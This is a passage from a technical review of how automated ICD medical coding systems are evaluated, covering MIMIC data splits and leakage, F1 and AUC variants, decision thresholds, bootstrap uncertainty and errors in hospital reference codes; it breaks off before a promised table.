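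The patient with the adrenal crisis was having her second such episode within a year, according to her note. The note from the first episode, if the database has it, probably lists the same adrenal disease, underactive thyroid and drugs. A model trained on that earlier note could get several of her codes right just by recognizing her history.

The CAML researchers avoided this by splitting MIMIC-III by patient, with 36,998 patients in the training set and nobody in both training and test sets. Nguyen and colleagues did the same for MIMIC-IV, with 90% of patients for training, 3.33% for validation and 6.67% for testing. This guarantees that a model has not seen the test patients, but it does not control which codes end up in the test set. The table uses counts from Nguyen and colleagues:

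| Dataset and part | Notes | Words per note | Codes per note | Distinct codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III full, training | 47,723 | 1,434 | 15.7 | 8,692 |
| MIMIC-III full, validation | 1,631 | 1,724 | 18.0 | 3,012 |
| MIMIC-III full, test | 3,372 | 1,731 | 17.4 | 4,085 |
| MIMIC-IV-ICD10, training | 110,442 | 1,662 | 16.1 | 25,230 |
| MIMIC-IV-ICD10, validation | 4,017 | 1,671 | 16.2 | 6,738 |
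| MIMIC-IV-ICD10, test | 7,851 | 1,642 | 15.8 | 9,159 |

Only 4,085 of the 8,922 codes in MIMIC-III full (46%) occur in the test set, and in MIMIC-IV-ICD10 only 35% do. For the absent codes, the test set can be used to detect when a model assigns them wrongly, but not to measure whether it would find them in a patient who has the condition. A paper's macro-F1 also depends on how it treats these codes.

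Another flaw of the old MIMIC-III split is that its test set isn't representative of the data. The test notes are about 300 words longer than the training notes and have almost two more codes each. With 3,372 test notes, a random division of patients would practically never produce such large gaps. The subsets of MIMIC-IV-ICD10 match each other much more closely.

Multi-label stratified sampling addresses both problems. An ordinary stratified sample keeps one proportion, such as the share of women, the same in every part. Here each note has about 16 codes, so the program has to balance thousands of proportions at once. The usual algorithm starts with the rarest code and assigns each note with that code to the part furthest below its target for it. It then updates the targets for the other codes on those notes and moves to the next rarest code. Rare codes go first because there are few notes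 left to correct an imbalance later.

The benefit is greatest for codes that only just pass a frequency filter. Suppose a code has ten examples and a program assigns notes independently at random. With 6.4% of notes in the test set, as in MIMIC-III full, the chance that the code is missing from the test set is

$$(1 - 0.064)^{10} \approx 0.52$$

If a code appears in ten notes and a random 16% of all notes go into the test set, the chance that none of the ten lands there is 0.17. Stratified sampling aims to put one or two of them in the test set every time. The splits in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* use this method.

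Splits with balanced codes can still place the same patient in more than one part. The abstract of that study mentions stratified sampling but not patient separation, so it is unclear from the abstract whether the 2023 splits also keep each patient in a single part. Anyone with access to MIMIC can check by looking up the patient number for each admission and counting the patients who appear in more than one part. Any overlap would tend to raise scores compared with the CAML split. A program can balance the codes and keep patients separate by pooling each patient's codes and then stratifying patients instead of notes.

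A third method trains on earlier notes and tests on later ones. This guarantees that the model has learned nothing from the test period, as when a hospital installs a coding system and uses it the following year. It also tests the model on new drugs, habits and codes. Patients who return can still appear in both sets unless the researchers exclude them.

None of the main MIMIC coding benchmarks splits its data by time, and the shifted dates make such a split difficult. For MIMIC-IV, a team could train on patients from the early three-year ranges and test on those from the last, though some notes near the boundary would be hard to place. The change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 is a natural dividing line, but the training and test sets would then differ in their codes as well as their years.

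Researchers can publish a split as a list of admission numbers without sharing any notes, and several have done so. *MIMIC-IV dataset split for automatic ICD coding* (dalgu90, 2023) links to another MIMIC-IV split, stored with the AnEMIC code, so at least three public splits date from that year. Older MIMIC-III studies also split the data differently. A table of top-50 and top-100 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* includes one from 2017 that trained on 80% of notes and tested on 10%, and one from 2020 that used the CAML test set of 1,730 notes.

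### One hospital's habits

In any split of MIMIC, the training and test notes come from the same hospital, so they share templates, abbreviations and coders. A classifier can learn which conditions these coders usually record and which they leave out, and it is then scored as correct for reproducing those choices on the test set.

The Danish study gives an example of a model learning such habits. The test set had 389 cases with a code for self-harm or a suicide attempt, and at the standard threshold the classifier found only 21.3% of them. Edin and colleagues examined which words had influenced it and found that it had picked out the relevant passages but still assigned low scores. They concluded that it had learned from training records in which staff often left these codes out. In other cases, staff had coded a condition that doctors had not documented, and the model learned to predict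 codes from administrative details in the note. Both habits improve results on test records from the same hospitals but are unlikely to help elsewhere.

The number of codes per patient is also partly a local habit. Edin and colleagues report a median of 14 codes per emergency patient at the Boston hospital and two in Danish emergency departments. They attribute the difference to how hospitals get paid and to who does the coding. US hospitals usually employ dedicated coders, while Danish hospitals relied on medical secretaries until 2016. Suppose a classifier trained in Boston outputs 14 codes for a Danish patient and includes both reference codes:

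$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2}{2 \times 2 + 12 + 0} = 0.25$$

The score is low even though the model has missed nothing, and some of its 12 extra codes may describe conditions the patient has.

This same-hospital advantage is legitimate for a hospital that will train a classifier on its own past notes, but misleading for one in another state that wants to use the Boston model as it is. A fair comparison with language models also depends on how much local information they get. A model that receives only a note and an instruction receives no information about how thorough the Boston coders were. RAG-Coding gets some from the two coded MDACE notes in its prompt. A language model trained on MIMIC notes gets much more, including how often the hospital uses each code.

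Habits also change over time, and Ji and colleagues point out that MIMIC-III reflects US practice only up to 2012 and contains only English notes. They also warn that researchers can get absorbed in redesigning networks to raise their scores on public benchmarks. Many researchers have compared models on the same 3,372 test notes since 2018, so some published designs may have an advantage on those notes that would shrink on new ones.

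### Test notes that a system may have seen

Leakage can also occur between datasets. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV both cover 2008 to 2012, so some stays are probably in both under different ID numbers. If the 302 MDACE charts were spread evenly over 2001 to 2012, about 125 would date from 2008 or later and could also be in MIMIC-IV.

The risk depends on which notes a classifier trained on. If it trained on the ICD-9 part of MIMIC-IV, its training data may include some of the MDACE stays and their hospital-assigned codes. The ICD-10 part can't include these stays because its notes begin in October 2015, though it may include later stays of the same patients. In the comparison on MDACE and MDACE-2025, PLM-ICD could output about 16,000 codes, which is close to the number of ICD-10 diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV. It therefore probably trained on the ICD-10 part, and the overlap should be a minor concern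 in that comparison.

The risk is harder to assess for language models, because developers seldom publish their training data. That data may include official code lists and guidelines, which pose no problem because coders may consult them too. It may also include the openly available coded notes from ACI-BENCH and the fragments of MIMIC notes printed in research papers. Large-scale exposure to MIMIC is less likely, because access to the notes requires a signed agreement. The MDACE codes are public, but they would be little help to a model that hadn't also seen the notes. A private test such as MedCode largely avoids the problem, but outsiders can't check its data.

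### Easy and hard patients

A test set with many easy cases can give a misleadingly high score even if it has no leakage. In *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network*, Malycha, White and colleagues (2026) trained CODEXA, a classifier for Australia's editions of the diagnosis and procedure codes, on 500,000 hospital episodes and tested it on another 50,000. Its F1 was 71% overall but 57.86% with routine kidney dialysis excluded.

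Dialysis visits are frequent and nearly identical, and software at these hospitals already codes them automatically. In the dialysis units, CODEXA scored 99.4% to 99.7%. About 18,000 of the test episodes were dialysis visits and 32,000 were more complex. If every episode counts equally, the average is

$$\frac{18{,}000 \times 0.995 + 32{,}000 \times 0.579}{50{,}000} \approx 0.73$$

This is close to the reported 71%. More than a third of the cases in the test set therefore hardly needed a new coding system. Results for other patients ranged from 78.7–86.9% in focused specialties such as neurology to 24–47% in psychiatry and in the care of patients with several complex illnesses.

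Malycha and colleagues compare the score of 57.86% with scores of 58% to 61% for PLM-ICD and MSMN on MIMIC, but advise caution because the data and code systems differ. The averaging may differ too. The reported precision of 64.72% and recall of 55.53% would give an F1 of 59.8%, so 57.86% is probably an average over episodes or codes, not a micro-F1. The test set consists of held-out episodes. If the split did not keep each patient's episodes together, the training data would contain many near-copies of the test cases, because dialysis patients typically come in several times a week. All but one of the researchers own shares in the company that developed the system, although they were open about the effect of dialysis on the headline score.

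The Danish results show a similar spread, with F1 across specialties ranging from 53% in child and adolescent psychiatry to 91% in clinical neurophysiology, where patients usually arrive with a suspected diagnosis that a standard test confirms or rules out. The overall micro-F1 of 71.8% is higher than PLM-ICD's 58.5% on MIMIC-IV, but it covers only three-character categories. With a million training patients, micro-F1 was 70.1% for categories and 54.6% for more detailed codes.

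Edin and colleagues also excluded many difficult cases before training and testing. They left out adult psychiatry because its records are so long, and any other case with more than 10,000 characters of notes. An average MIMIC-IV note with ICD-10 codes is that long, assuming about six characters per word, including spaces, so the same filter would remove a large share of MIMIC, including many of the patients with the most codes.

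Scores vary by patient age within MIMIC. Shim, Lowet and colleagues (2022) retrained MultiResCNN on MIMIC-III top-50 in *An exploratory data analysis* and found a micro-F1 of 0.539 for patients aged 18 to 29 and 0.671 for those aged 90 or over. These groups make up only 3.7% and 5.3% of the training notes, respectively, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the difference well.

A better predictor was how unusual a group's codes were. Shim and colleagues represented each patient $i$ as a list $\mathbf{v}_i$ of 50 ones and zeros, one per code, and the whole dataset as the average list $\mathbf{u}$. For a group $k$ with $N_k$ patients, they computed the mean distance from that average:

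$$D_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\left(1 - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_i\rVert}\right)$$

The distance was 0.746 for the youngest adults and 0.560 for the oldest patients. Across all groups, F1 was clearly lower where the distance was larger, but it was only weakly related to the number of training notes. The same model should therefore score below its MIMIC average at a hospital with many young patients.

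The distance reflects how unusual a patient's codes are, but it also tends to be larger for patients with few codes. Younger patients have fewer codes, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The estimate for young adults is also imprecise, because it is based on only about 64 notes if their share of the test set is the same as in training.

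## Metrics, thresholds and averaging

PLM-ICD's macro-F1 on MIMIC-IV with ICD-10 is 0.211 in one benchmark and 0.049 in another, though its micro-F1 hardly differs (0.585 and 0.570). Rare codes explain much of the gap, but part of their effect probably comes from how macro-F1 is calculated, because the two benchmarks seem to average over different lists of codes.

### Codes missing from the test set

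*Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* reports that earlier work calculated macro-F1 incorrectly and that correcting the calculation doubles the score. The error involves codes that appear in no test note. Such a code has no true positives or false negatives, so if the system never predicts it either, its F1 is 0/0, which is undefined. Earlier work set F1 to zero for these codes and kept them in the average.

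Let $C$ be the full label set and $T$ the codes that occur in the test notes. The old and corrected scores are

$$F_1^{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in T} F_{1,c}, \qquad F_1^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} F_{1,c}$$

The sums are identical, so the two scores differ only by the factor $|C|/|T|$, which for MIMIC-III full is 8,922/4,085, or about 2.2. Under the old rule, a system that coded every test note perfectly would have a macro-F1 of only 0.46.

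The factor is the same for every model on a given test set, so the old rule doesn't change the order of models within a paper, but it distorts comparisons between papers. The corrected rule has the small drawback of ignoring false positives on the absent codes, though micro-F1 still counts them.

Evaluators also need to decide whether to score codes that occur only in the test notes. LibMultiLabel (2026), a software library from the group of Chih-Jen Lin, who worked on *Mimic-IV-ICD*, leaves them out by default because a model that can't predict them would get zero on each. Its documentation recommends including them when some of the methods can predict unseen codes. Language-model systems can, so leaving these codes out would hide one of their advantages over fixed-label classifiers.

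### PLM-ICD at 0.211 and 0.049

The lower score comes from Nguyen and colleagues. If they averaged over all 26,096 codes instead of the 9,159 in the test set, the corrected score is

$$0.049 \times \frac{26{,}096}{9{,}159} \approx 0.14$$

The published code makes this likely but doesn't confirm it. A version of Huang and colleagues' PLM-ICD program, set up for these datasets, loads a list of all the ICD-10 codes for the test run. The estimate of 0.14 assumes that the scoring step uses the whole list, but the program's instructions don't describe how that step averages.

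Other scores fit the same explanation. The table applies the correction to three models that appear in both benchmarks. For ICD-9, it uses 11,331 codes in total and 6,264 in the test set. The last column has the scores from *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*.

| Model and edition | Macro-F1, Nguyen | Rescaled to test codes | Macro-F1, Edin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, ICD-9 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
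| LAAT, ICD-9 | 0.131 | 0.237 | 0.264 |
| PLM-ICD, ICD-9 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.298 |
| CAML, ICD-10 | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| LAAT, ICD-10 | 0.045 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| PLM-ICD, ICD-10 | 0.049 | 0.140 | 0.211 |

On ICD-9, rescaling shrinks the gaps from 8–15 points to less than 4. On ICD-10, a gap of about seven points remains for PLM-ICD, and the filter on rare codes is the first candidate explanation. Only 7,613 of the 26,096 codes have more than ten examples. If PLM-ICD scored zero on all the others, its mean F1 on these 7,613 codes would be at least 0.049 × 26,096/7,613, or 0.17. On that assumption, the filter accounts for at least three of the seven points.

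The rest could come from the different splits or from tuning. Edin and colleagues tuned the decision threshold of every model, while Nguyen and colleagues mostly reused the settings from the original papers.

Micro-F1 avoids most of this problem because a code that appears in neither the test notes nor the output adds nothing to the pooled counts, however long the label set is.

### Two formulas with one name

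Even with an agreed list of codes, "macro-F1" can mean two things. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both formulas in published work. The first is the mean of the per-code F1 scores, as defined earlier. The second averages precision and recall over the codes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

$$F_1^{*} = \frac{2\bar{P}\bar{R}}{\bar{P}+\bar{R}}$$

Suppose a test has two codes, and the system assigns one too often and the other too rarely. It assigns the code for sleep apnea to 100 patients, including all 10 who have it in the reference. It assigns the code for a history of smoking to only 10 of the 100 patients who have it in the reference, and to nobody else.

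| Code | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| History of smoking | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The first formula gives 0.18 and the second 0.55. The second score is higher because the formula combines the good recall on one condition with the good precision on the other, even though the system codes both conditions badly.

Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula always gives a score at least as high as the first, and that the gap can approach 0.5. In their extreme example, the second formula gives 0.505 and the first gives 0.0196. The two formulas can also rank systems differently. In another example, adding a bias towards one class raises the second score from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the first from 0.49 to 0.48. When precision and recall are similar within each class, the difference is negligible.

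They recommend the mean of the F1 scores, which seems right for medical coding, where a model may easily overuse common codes and underuse rare ones. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) adds that the second formula, the F1 of mean precision and mean recall, doesn't break down into one contribution per class, so a researcher can't trace a higher score to particular codes. Nguyen and colleagues describe their metric as the mean of the F1 scores. The rescaling above would work with either formula, because absent codes shrink mean precision and mean recall by the same factor.

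### Setting the threshold

A classifier's F1 also depends on its decision threshold. The table shows invented classifier scores for the patient with the adrenal crisis, whose five reference codes appeared earlier. The last column gives the F1 for the note if the classifier outputs that row's code and every code above it.

| Rank | Code | Score | In the reference | F1 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
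| 1 | E27.1, adrenal insufficiency | 0.92 | Yes | 0.33 |
| 2 | E03.9, hypothyroidism | 0.81 | Yes | 0.57 |
| 3 | I10, hypertension | 0.55 | No | 0.50 |
| 4 | E86.0, dehydration | 0.44 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 5 | F32.9, depression | 0.36 | Yes | 0.80 |
| 6 | K21.9, acid reflux | 0.28 | No | 0.73 |
| 7 | A08.4, viral intestinal infection | 0.22 | Yes | 0.83 |
| 8 | E11.9, type 2 diabetes | 0.10 | No | 0.77 |

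At the common default threshold of 0.5, the system outputs three codes and F1 is 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 increases the output to five codes and F1 to 0.80, without any change to the model.

A default of 0.5 is usually too high for F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that the best threshold is half the best achievable F1, provided the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the codes with a score of 0.3 are correct, and so on. A short calculation gives the intuition. Let $O$ be the number of codes in the output and $R$ the number in the reference, so that $F_1 = 2TP/(O+R)$. Adding one more code, with probability $p$ of being right, helps on average if

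$$\frac{2TP + 2p}{O + R + 1} > \frac{2TP}{O + R}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

A calibrated model whose best micro-F1 is 0.585 should therefore use a threshold of about 0.29. Such a model's best threshold is never above 0.5, since F1 can't exceed 1. Real classifiers are often poorly calibrated, so researchers try a range of thresholds on the validation notes and keep the best one. The threshold of 0.45 that Yock and colleagues used for PLM-ICD could be right for their copy of the model, even though the rule gives a lower value.

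Tuning the decision threshold matters most when only one of the compared models is tuned. If researchers tune the threshold for their new model but leave the baseline at 0.5, the new model may score higher only because the baseline outputs too few codes. A language-model system can have the same advantage, because its developers usually adjust the prompt until the system lists a sensible number of codes.

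A single threshold is still a compromise between codes. *ShifaMind* (2026), which tests a classifier on common MIMIC-IV codes, uses 0.5 for all of them. F1 ranges from 0.912 for Z95.1 (an earlier heart bypass) to 0.457 for D72.829 (a raised white cell count). If the scores are calibrated, 0.5 is nearly right for the first code and probably much too high for the second. More data wouldn't necessarily fix the weaker codes. The code for a history of nicotine dependence has an F1 of only 0.545 with 62,803 admissions, while Z95.1 has 11,267 admissions.

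The gap widens on a full label set, where many codes have a best F1 near 0.1 and a best threshold near 0.05. A threshold tuned for micro-F1 suits the frequent codes, so it tends to lower macro-F1.

Researchers can instead tune one threshold per code, which LibMultiLabel's documentation describes as effective for macro-F1. For linear models, LibMultiLabel chooses each threshold by three-fold cross-validation, training on two-thirds of the notes, checking thresholds on the other third, and repeating this for each third. But in MIMIC-IV-ICD10, the validation notes contain only 6,738 of the 26,096 codes, so about three-quarters of the codes have no positive example there to tune on. If a code has only one or two examples, its threshold depends on those particular notes. A sensible compromise would be to use separate thresholds for common codes and a shared one for the rest.

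### Why AUC is so high

Papers often report AUC as well, partly because it doesn't depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Macro AUC is calculated for each code and then averaged, while micro AUC is calculated once over all pairs of a note and a code.

A poor model can still have a high AUC, because almost every code is wrong for almost every note and most of the wrong codes are easy to rule out. Suppose a second, much worse model uses a label set of 7,942 codes and ranks 45 wrong codes above all five correct ones for the adrenal crisis note. It still ranks the correct codes above the other 7,892 wrong ones, so its AUC within this note is 1 − 45/7,937, or 0.994, even though a coder would have to reject 45 suggestions before reaching a correct one.

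Average precision is much more sensitive to such errors. It goes down the ranked list, computes precision at each correct code, and takes the mean. For the model in the threshold table, that gives

$$AP = \frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{4}{5} + \frac{5}{7}\right) = 0.85$$

The worse model ranks the correct codes 46th to 50th, which gives an average precision of 0.06. The AUCs of the two models differ by less than 0.01.

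The published results follow the same pattern, with AUC varying less than mean average precision or F1. In the benchmark by Edin and colleagues, PLM-ICD's macro AUC on MIMIC-IV is 0.972 with ICD-9 and 0.966 with ICD-10, while its mean average precision is 0.680 and 0.619. Micro AUC also differs little among the six models on ICD-10. The plain CNN has 0.975 and PLM-ICD has 0.992, but their micro-F1 scores are 0.472 and 0.585.

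AUC and F1 can also rank models differently. On the full ICD-10 set of Nguyen and colleagues, PLM-ICD is first of five models by micro-F1 but fourth by macro AUC, with 0.919 compared with 0.971 for MSMN. This may reflect a real strength of MSMN, whose synonyms could help it rank the few notes that have a very rare code above the thousands that don't. But those notes can still score below the threshold, in which case the model doesn't assign the code to the patient's record.

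AUC can be computed for a code only if the test set has at least one note with that code and one without it, so macro AUC has to leave out codes that are absent from the test set. A paper may therefore report, in the same row of a table, AUC averaged over 9,159 codes and F1 averaged over 26,096.

### Precision among the highest-scored codes

Precision at $k$, written P@k, is the share of a note's $k$ highest-scored codes that are correct, averaged over notes. It suits software that shows a coder a short list of suggestions. In the threshold table, P@5 is 4/5 and P@8 is 5/8.

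Changing $k$ changes the score a lot. PLM-ICD has a P@8 of 0.699 and a P@15 of 0.550 on the filtered MIMIC-IV ICD-10 data. Nguyen and colleagues use $k = 8$ for the full label set and $k = 5$ for the top 50 codes. *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) cites inconsistent values of $k$ as one reason results are hard to compare, and reports both precision and recall at 5. It argues that recall matters more in practice because finding a missing code in the record takes longer than rejecting a wrong suggestion.

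The highest possible score also depends on how many reference codes a note has. A note with two codes can't have a P@5 above 0.4, and a note with 16 can't have a recall at 5 above 0.31. R-precision avoids this by setting $k$ to the number of reference codes in each note, so a perfect ranking always scores 1. PLM-ICD's R-precision is 0.579, close to its micro-F1 of 0.585. But R-precision relies on the correct number of codes for each note, which a system in a hospital wouldn't know.

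### Scores for whole notes

Exact match is the share of notes for which the predicted codes are identical to the reference codes. PLM-ICD scores 1.0% with ICD-9 and 0.4% with ICD-10. These rates are low because a single disagreement stops a note from counting as a match. If a system got each of a note's 15 codes right 90% of the time, independently, it would get all of them right for only 21% of such notes, even if it never added an extra code.

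The six models all have exact match scores of 0.3% or 0.4% on ICD-10, which are too close to rank them by. Exact match is more useful for narrow tasks with one or two codes per case, or for estimating how many records could go through without correction.

The Jaccard score is more forgiving. It divides the number of codes in both sets by the number in either set. *HieNet* (2022), which presents a classifier that uses the code hierarchy, averages it over notes:

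$$J = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|Y_i \cap \hat{Y}_i|}{|Y_i \cup \hat{Y}_i|}$$

Here $m$ is the number of notes, and $Y_i$ and $\hat{Y}_i$ are the two sets of codes for note $i$. In the appendicitis case, the two sets share two of three distinct codes, so the Jaccard score is 0.67, compared with an F1 of 0.8. For a single note, Jaccard equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so it adds no information beyond F1. Human coders can also be scored on exact match and Jaccard, which makes both useful for judging how far coders agree.

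Besides micro and macro F1, there is a third kind, which averages the F1 scores of individual notes. Suppose a system codes a short note perfectly, with two codes. On a long note with 30 reference codes, it outputs 20, of which 12 are right. The F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.48, and their mean is 0.74. Pooling the counts instead gives a micro F1 of 28/54, or 0.52. Notes with few codes have much more weight in the mean, so readers need to know which kind of F1 a paper reports.

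### Credit for near misses

All these scores penalize a code with a wrong final digit as much as an unrelated code. In the earlier sepsis example, the system output R65.20 (severe sepsis without shock) instead of R65.21 (with shock) and got an F1 of zero.

Hierarchical scores give partial credit. *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) sets out the formulas. The simplest version adds every code's ancestors to both sets before counting. If these are R65.2, R65 and the chapter, the two sets share three of their four members:

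$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 3}{2 \times 3 + 1 + 1} = 0.75$$

Stopping at the three-character category would give 0.67, so a hierarchical score means little unless the paper states which levels it counts. Including the chapter also gives poor answers some credit. If the system outputs R50.9 (fever), the sets share only the chapter, but F1 is still 0.29.

Sets don't record how many related codes a system gives. If the reference has one code for heart failure and the system outputs three, the category I50 appears once in each expanded set and counts as correct. *CoPHE* (2021) corrects this by keeping counts. For each note $d$ and code family $c$, it compares the number of codes in the output, $\hat{n}_{c,d}$, with the number in the reference, $n_{c,d}$:

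$$TP_{c,d} = \min(\hat{n}_{c,d},\, n_{c,d})$$

The heart failure example has one true positive in the family, and the two surplus codes are false positives. The University of Edinburgh's *A Hierarchical Evaluation Metric for Document Classification* recommends reporting CoPHE alongside the set-based and ordinary scores. If CoPHE is lower than the set-based score, the system assigns too many or too few codes in some families.

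Ji and colleagues describe another option in their review, a confusion table that separates mix-ups within a family from those between families. Hierarchical scoring has also spread to related tasks. *H-DDx* (2025) applies the set-based version to differential diagnosis, in which a model lists the diseases a patient might have. It then averages the scores over patients.

The code hierarchy is only a rough guide to how bad a mistake is. In the Chinese record of the duodenal polyp, the tempting wrong code and the right one are in different chapters, so a system gets no credit for an understandable error. A system that predicts S72.141 instead of S72.141D gets almost full credit, but a hospital can't bill with S72.141. Scores based on the hierarchy are good for finding out what kind of mistakes a system makes, but exact codes still matter most for billing.

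### Systems that return only a list

Many of these metrics cannot be computed from a list of codes alone. The table gives PLM-ICD's results on the filtered MIMIC-IV ICD-10 data and the output a system must produce for each score.

| Metric | PLM-ICD | What the system must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 0.585 | A set of codes |
| Macro-F1 | 0.211 | A set of codes |
| Exact match | 0.004 | A set of codes |
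| P@8 | 0.699 | A ranking of at least eight codes |
| R-precision | 0.579 | A ranking as long as the reference |
| Mean average precision | 0.619 | A ranking of all codes |
| Macro AUC | 0.966 | Scores for every code, comparable across notes |

Jaccard and the hierarchical metrics also need only the set of predicted codes. A typical language-model system returns just that set, with no score for the codes it leaves out. Motzfeldt and colleagues therefore report F1, exact match and recall, and *Beyond ICD Codes* computes F1, precision and recall on the final set of codes.

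A researcher could treat the order of the model's list of codes as a confidence ranking, but the model may follow coding rules, which put the principal diagnosis first even if another code has higher confidence. Prompting the model for confidence scores is easy, but the researcher would have to check whether the scores are reliable.

Another way to score a code is to run the system on the same note several times and use the share of runs that include that code. With ten runs, this takes ten times as much computation and gives only 11 possible values, and all codes that never appear tie at zero. The scores could be enough for a precision-recall curve over the codes the system finds, but not for a meaningful comparison of AUC with a classifier that scores thousands of codes.

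### Uncertainty from notes and from runs

A different sample of test notes would give a somewhat different score, and the bootstrap estimates how different. For a test set of 150 notes, the program draws 150 notes at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form an approximate confidence interval. The program should draw whole notes, because the codes in one note depend on each other. If some patients have several notes, it should draw patients and include all their notes.

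The size of the test set matters most. Suppose F1 varies between notes with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is an assumption for illustration. The mean over notes then has a 95% interval of about $\pm 1.96 \times 0.2/\sqrt{n}$:

| Test set | Notes or stays | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| MDACE, as used by Gan and colleagues | 61 | ±0.050 |
| Yock and colleagues | 150 | ±0.032 |
| MIMIC-III full | 3,372 | ±0.007 |
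| MIMIC-IV ICD-10 (Edin) | 19,931 | ±0.003 |

A lead of two points is convincing on the last of these and could easily be chance on the first.

When two systems code the same notes, a paired bootstrap is better than comparing two separate confidence intervals. It scores both systems on each resample of the notes and records the difference, so the effect of notes that are hard for both mostly cancels out. Wizwand's leaderboard page *ICD Coding on MIMIC-IV (test)* lists comparisons of this kind from May 2026. In one, a new model has a macro-F1 of 0.712 and LAAT has 0.711 (p = 0.452), so there is no good evidence that the new model is better.

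The new model also leads PLM-ICD by six points, 0.712 to 0.650. But PLM-ICD trails CAML (0.674) in the same table, while it beats CAML in both MIMIC-IV benchmarks. A poor configuration or threshold for PLM-ICD could explain the difference. Resampling the notes can't detect that, because it reuses the same predictions.

Systems whose output varies between runs need to be tested more than once. Retraining a classifier with a different random seed changes its scores slightly, and a language model may code the same note differently on each run. *Beyond ICD Codes* reports means over five random seeds with 95% confidence intervals.

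Suppose five runs of an agent score 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. The mean is 0.53, the standard deviation is 0.016, and the usual formula for five values gives an interval of ±0.02. This interval covers only the variation between runs on these notes. If there are only 61 notes, the ±0.05 from the choice of notes is the larger uncertainty, and more runs would barely reduce it. To cover both, the program can draw notes at random and then pick one of the five runs for each drawn note. Reporting only the best run would raise the score by 0.02 here without any improvement in the agent.

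Bootstrapping macro-F1 needs extra care because a code that occurs in only one test note is missing from about 37% of the resamples. The program must then either drop the code or count its F1 as zero. Counting absent codes as zero halved the old macro-F1 scores on MIMIC-III.

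## Errors in the reference codes and the accuracy of human coders

A confidence interval shows how much a score depends on the choice of test notes, but it doesn't account for mistakes in the reference codes. MIMIC's reference codes are the ones the hospital's coders recorded for billing, and nobody has checked the whole set against the notes.

A missing code can mean that the patient didn't have the condition, that the coder thought it had no effect on the stay, or that the coder overlooked it. The dataset doesn't distinguish between these cases. Cheng and colleagues also found that some coders add codes for symptoms and external causes while others skip them, because these codes don't affect the bill.

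Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimate that checking the MIMIC-III codes by hand would take two coders about 115 weeks and cost $316,000, with each coder recoding all 52,726 summaries. This assumes five minutes per summary, which is optimistic because an inpatient case usually takes about half an hour.

### Conditions the hospital left out

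Searle and colleagues used software to look for missing codes instead. About 92% of MIMIC-III summaries have a section that lists the discharge diagnoses, often in abbreviations such as "HTN" for hypertension. The researchers ran MedCAT, a program that links medical terms to standard concepts, on these sections and converted the results to ICD-9 codes. They kept to the 400 most frequent codes, which make up 76% of all assigned codes, and worked in four steps:

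1. They compared MedCAT's codes with the hospital's.
2. For each of the 400 codes, they read ten sections where the hospital had assigned the code but MedCAT hadn't found it. This gave 864 further examples of how doctors write these diagnoses, which they added to the program.
3. They ran the improved program on all the sections again.
4. They checked up to ten of its predictions per code, both for codes that the hospital had assigned and for codes that it hadn't.

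A qualified coder and a doctoral student without coding experience did the final check. They judged 95.5% of the matching codes and 87.9% of the unassigned ones correct.

Among the ten most frequent codes, the share of potentially missing cases ranged from 0 to 35%, so the 35% is the worst result for a single code, not an average for MIMIC-III. For 401.9, high blood pressure, Searle and colleagues found 3,312 potentially missing cases, or 16%. This seems to be a percentage of the roughly 20,000 stays that do have the code, and it falls to about 14% of all the stays that should have it.

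Some of these cases are probably not errors. About one in eight of the unassigned codes failed the check, and coding rules sometimes call for a different code. For example, a patient with both hypertension and chronic kidney disease gets a combined code, so "HTN" without 401.9 can be correct. But MedCAT processed only one section of each summary, so it missed any condition that doctors mentioned only elsewhere.

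Longer diagnosis lists had more potentially missing codes (a correlation of 0.50) but only slightly more assigned ones (0.17). Searle and colleagues suggest that coders with daily quotas miss more codes in complicated cases. This is plausible, but a longer list also gives the program more chances to find a term, correctly or not.

### Codes without evidence in the summary

Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the hospital's codes have no evidence in the summary because its coders worked from the full chart. A system that reads only the summary has to guess these codes or miss them.

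*LearnActCoder* (2026) presents a coding agent that stores lessons from its mistakes. A language model sorted the agent's disagreements with the reference codes and attributed 24.9% of them to apparent gaps in the documentation. Many of these involved codes for a patient's history or status. The figure is a rough estimate, because no professional coder checked the model's labels.

MDACE provides better evidence because its coders read other eligible documents as well as the summary. The hospital had recorded 5,250 codes for the 302 inpatient charts, and Cheng and colleagues' coders confirmed only 2,370 (45.1%). A third of the other 2,880 were procedure codes, which the coders couldn't assign because many charts lack operative notes. Excluding those, the coders confirmed about 55%. They also added 1,044 codes that the hospital hadn't recorded.

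These counts make it possible to score the hospital's own codes as if they were a system's output, with MDACE as the reference:

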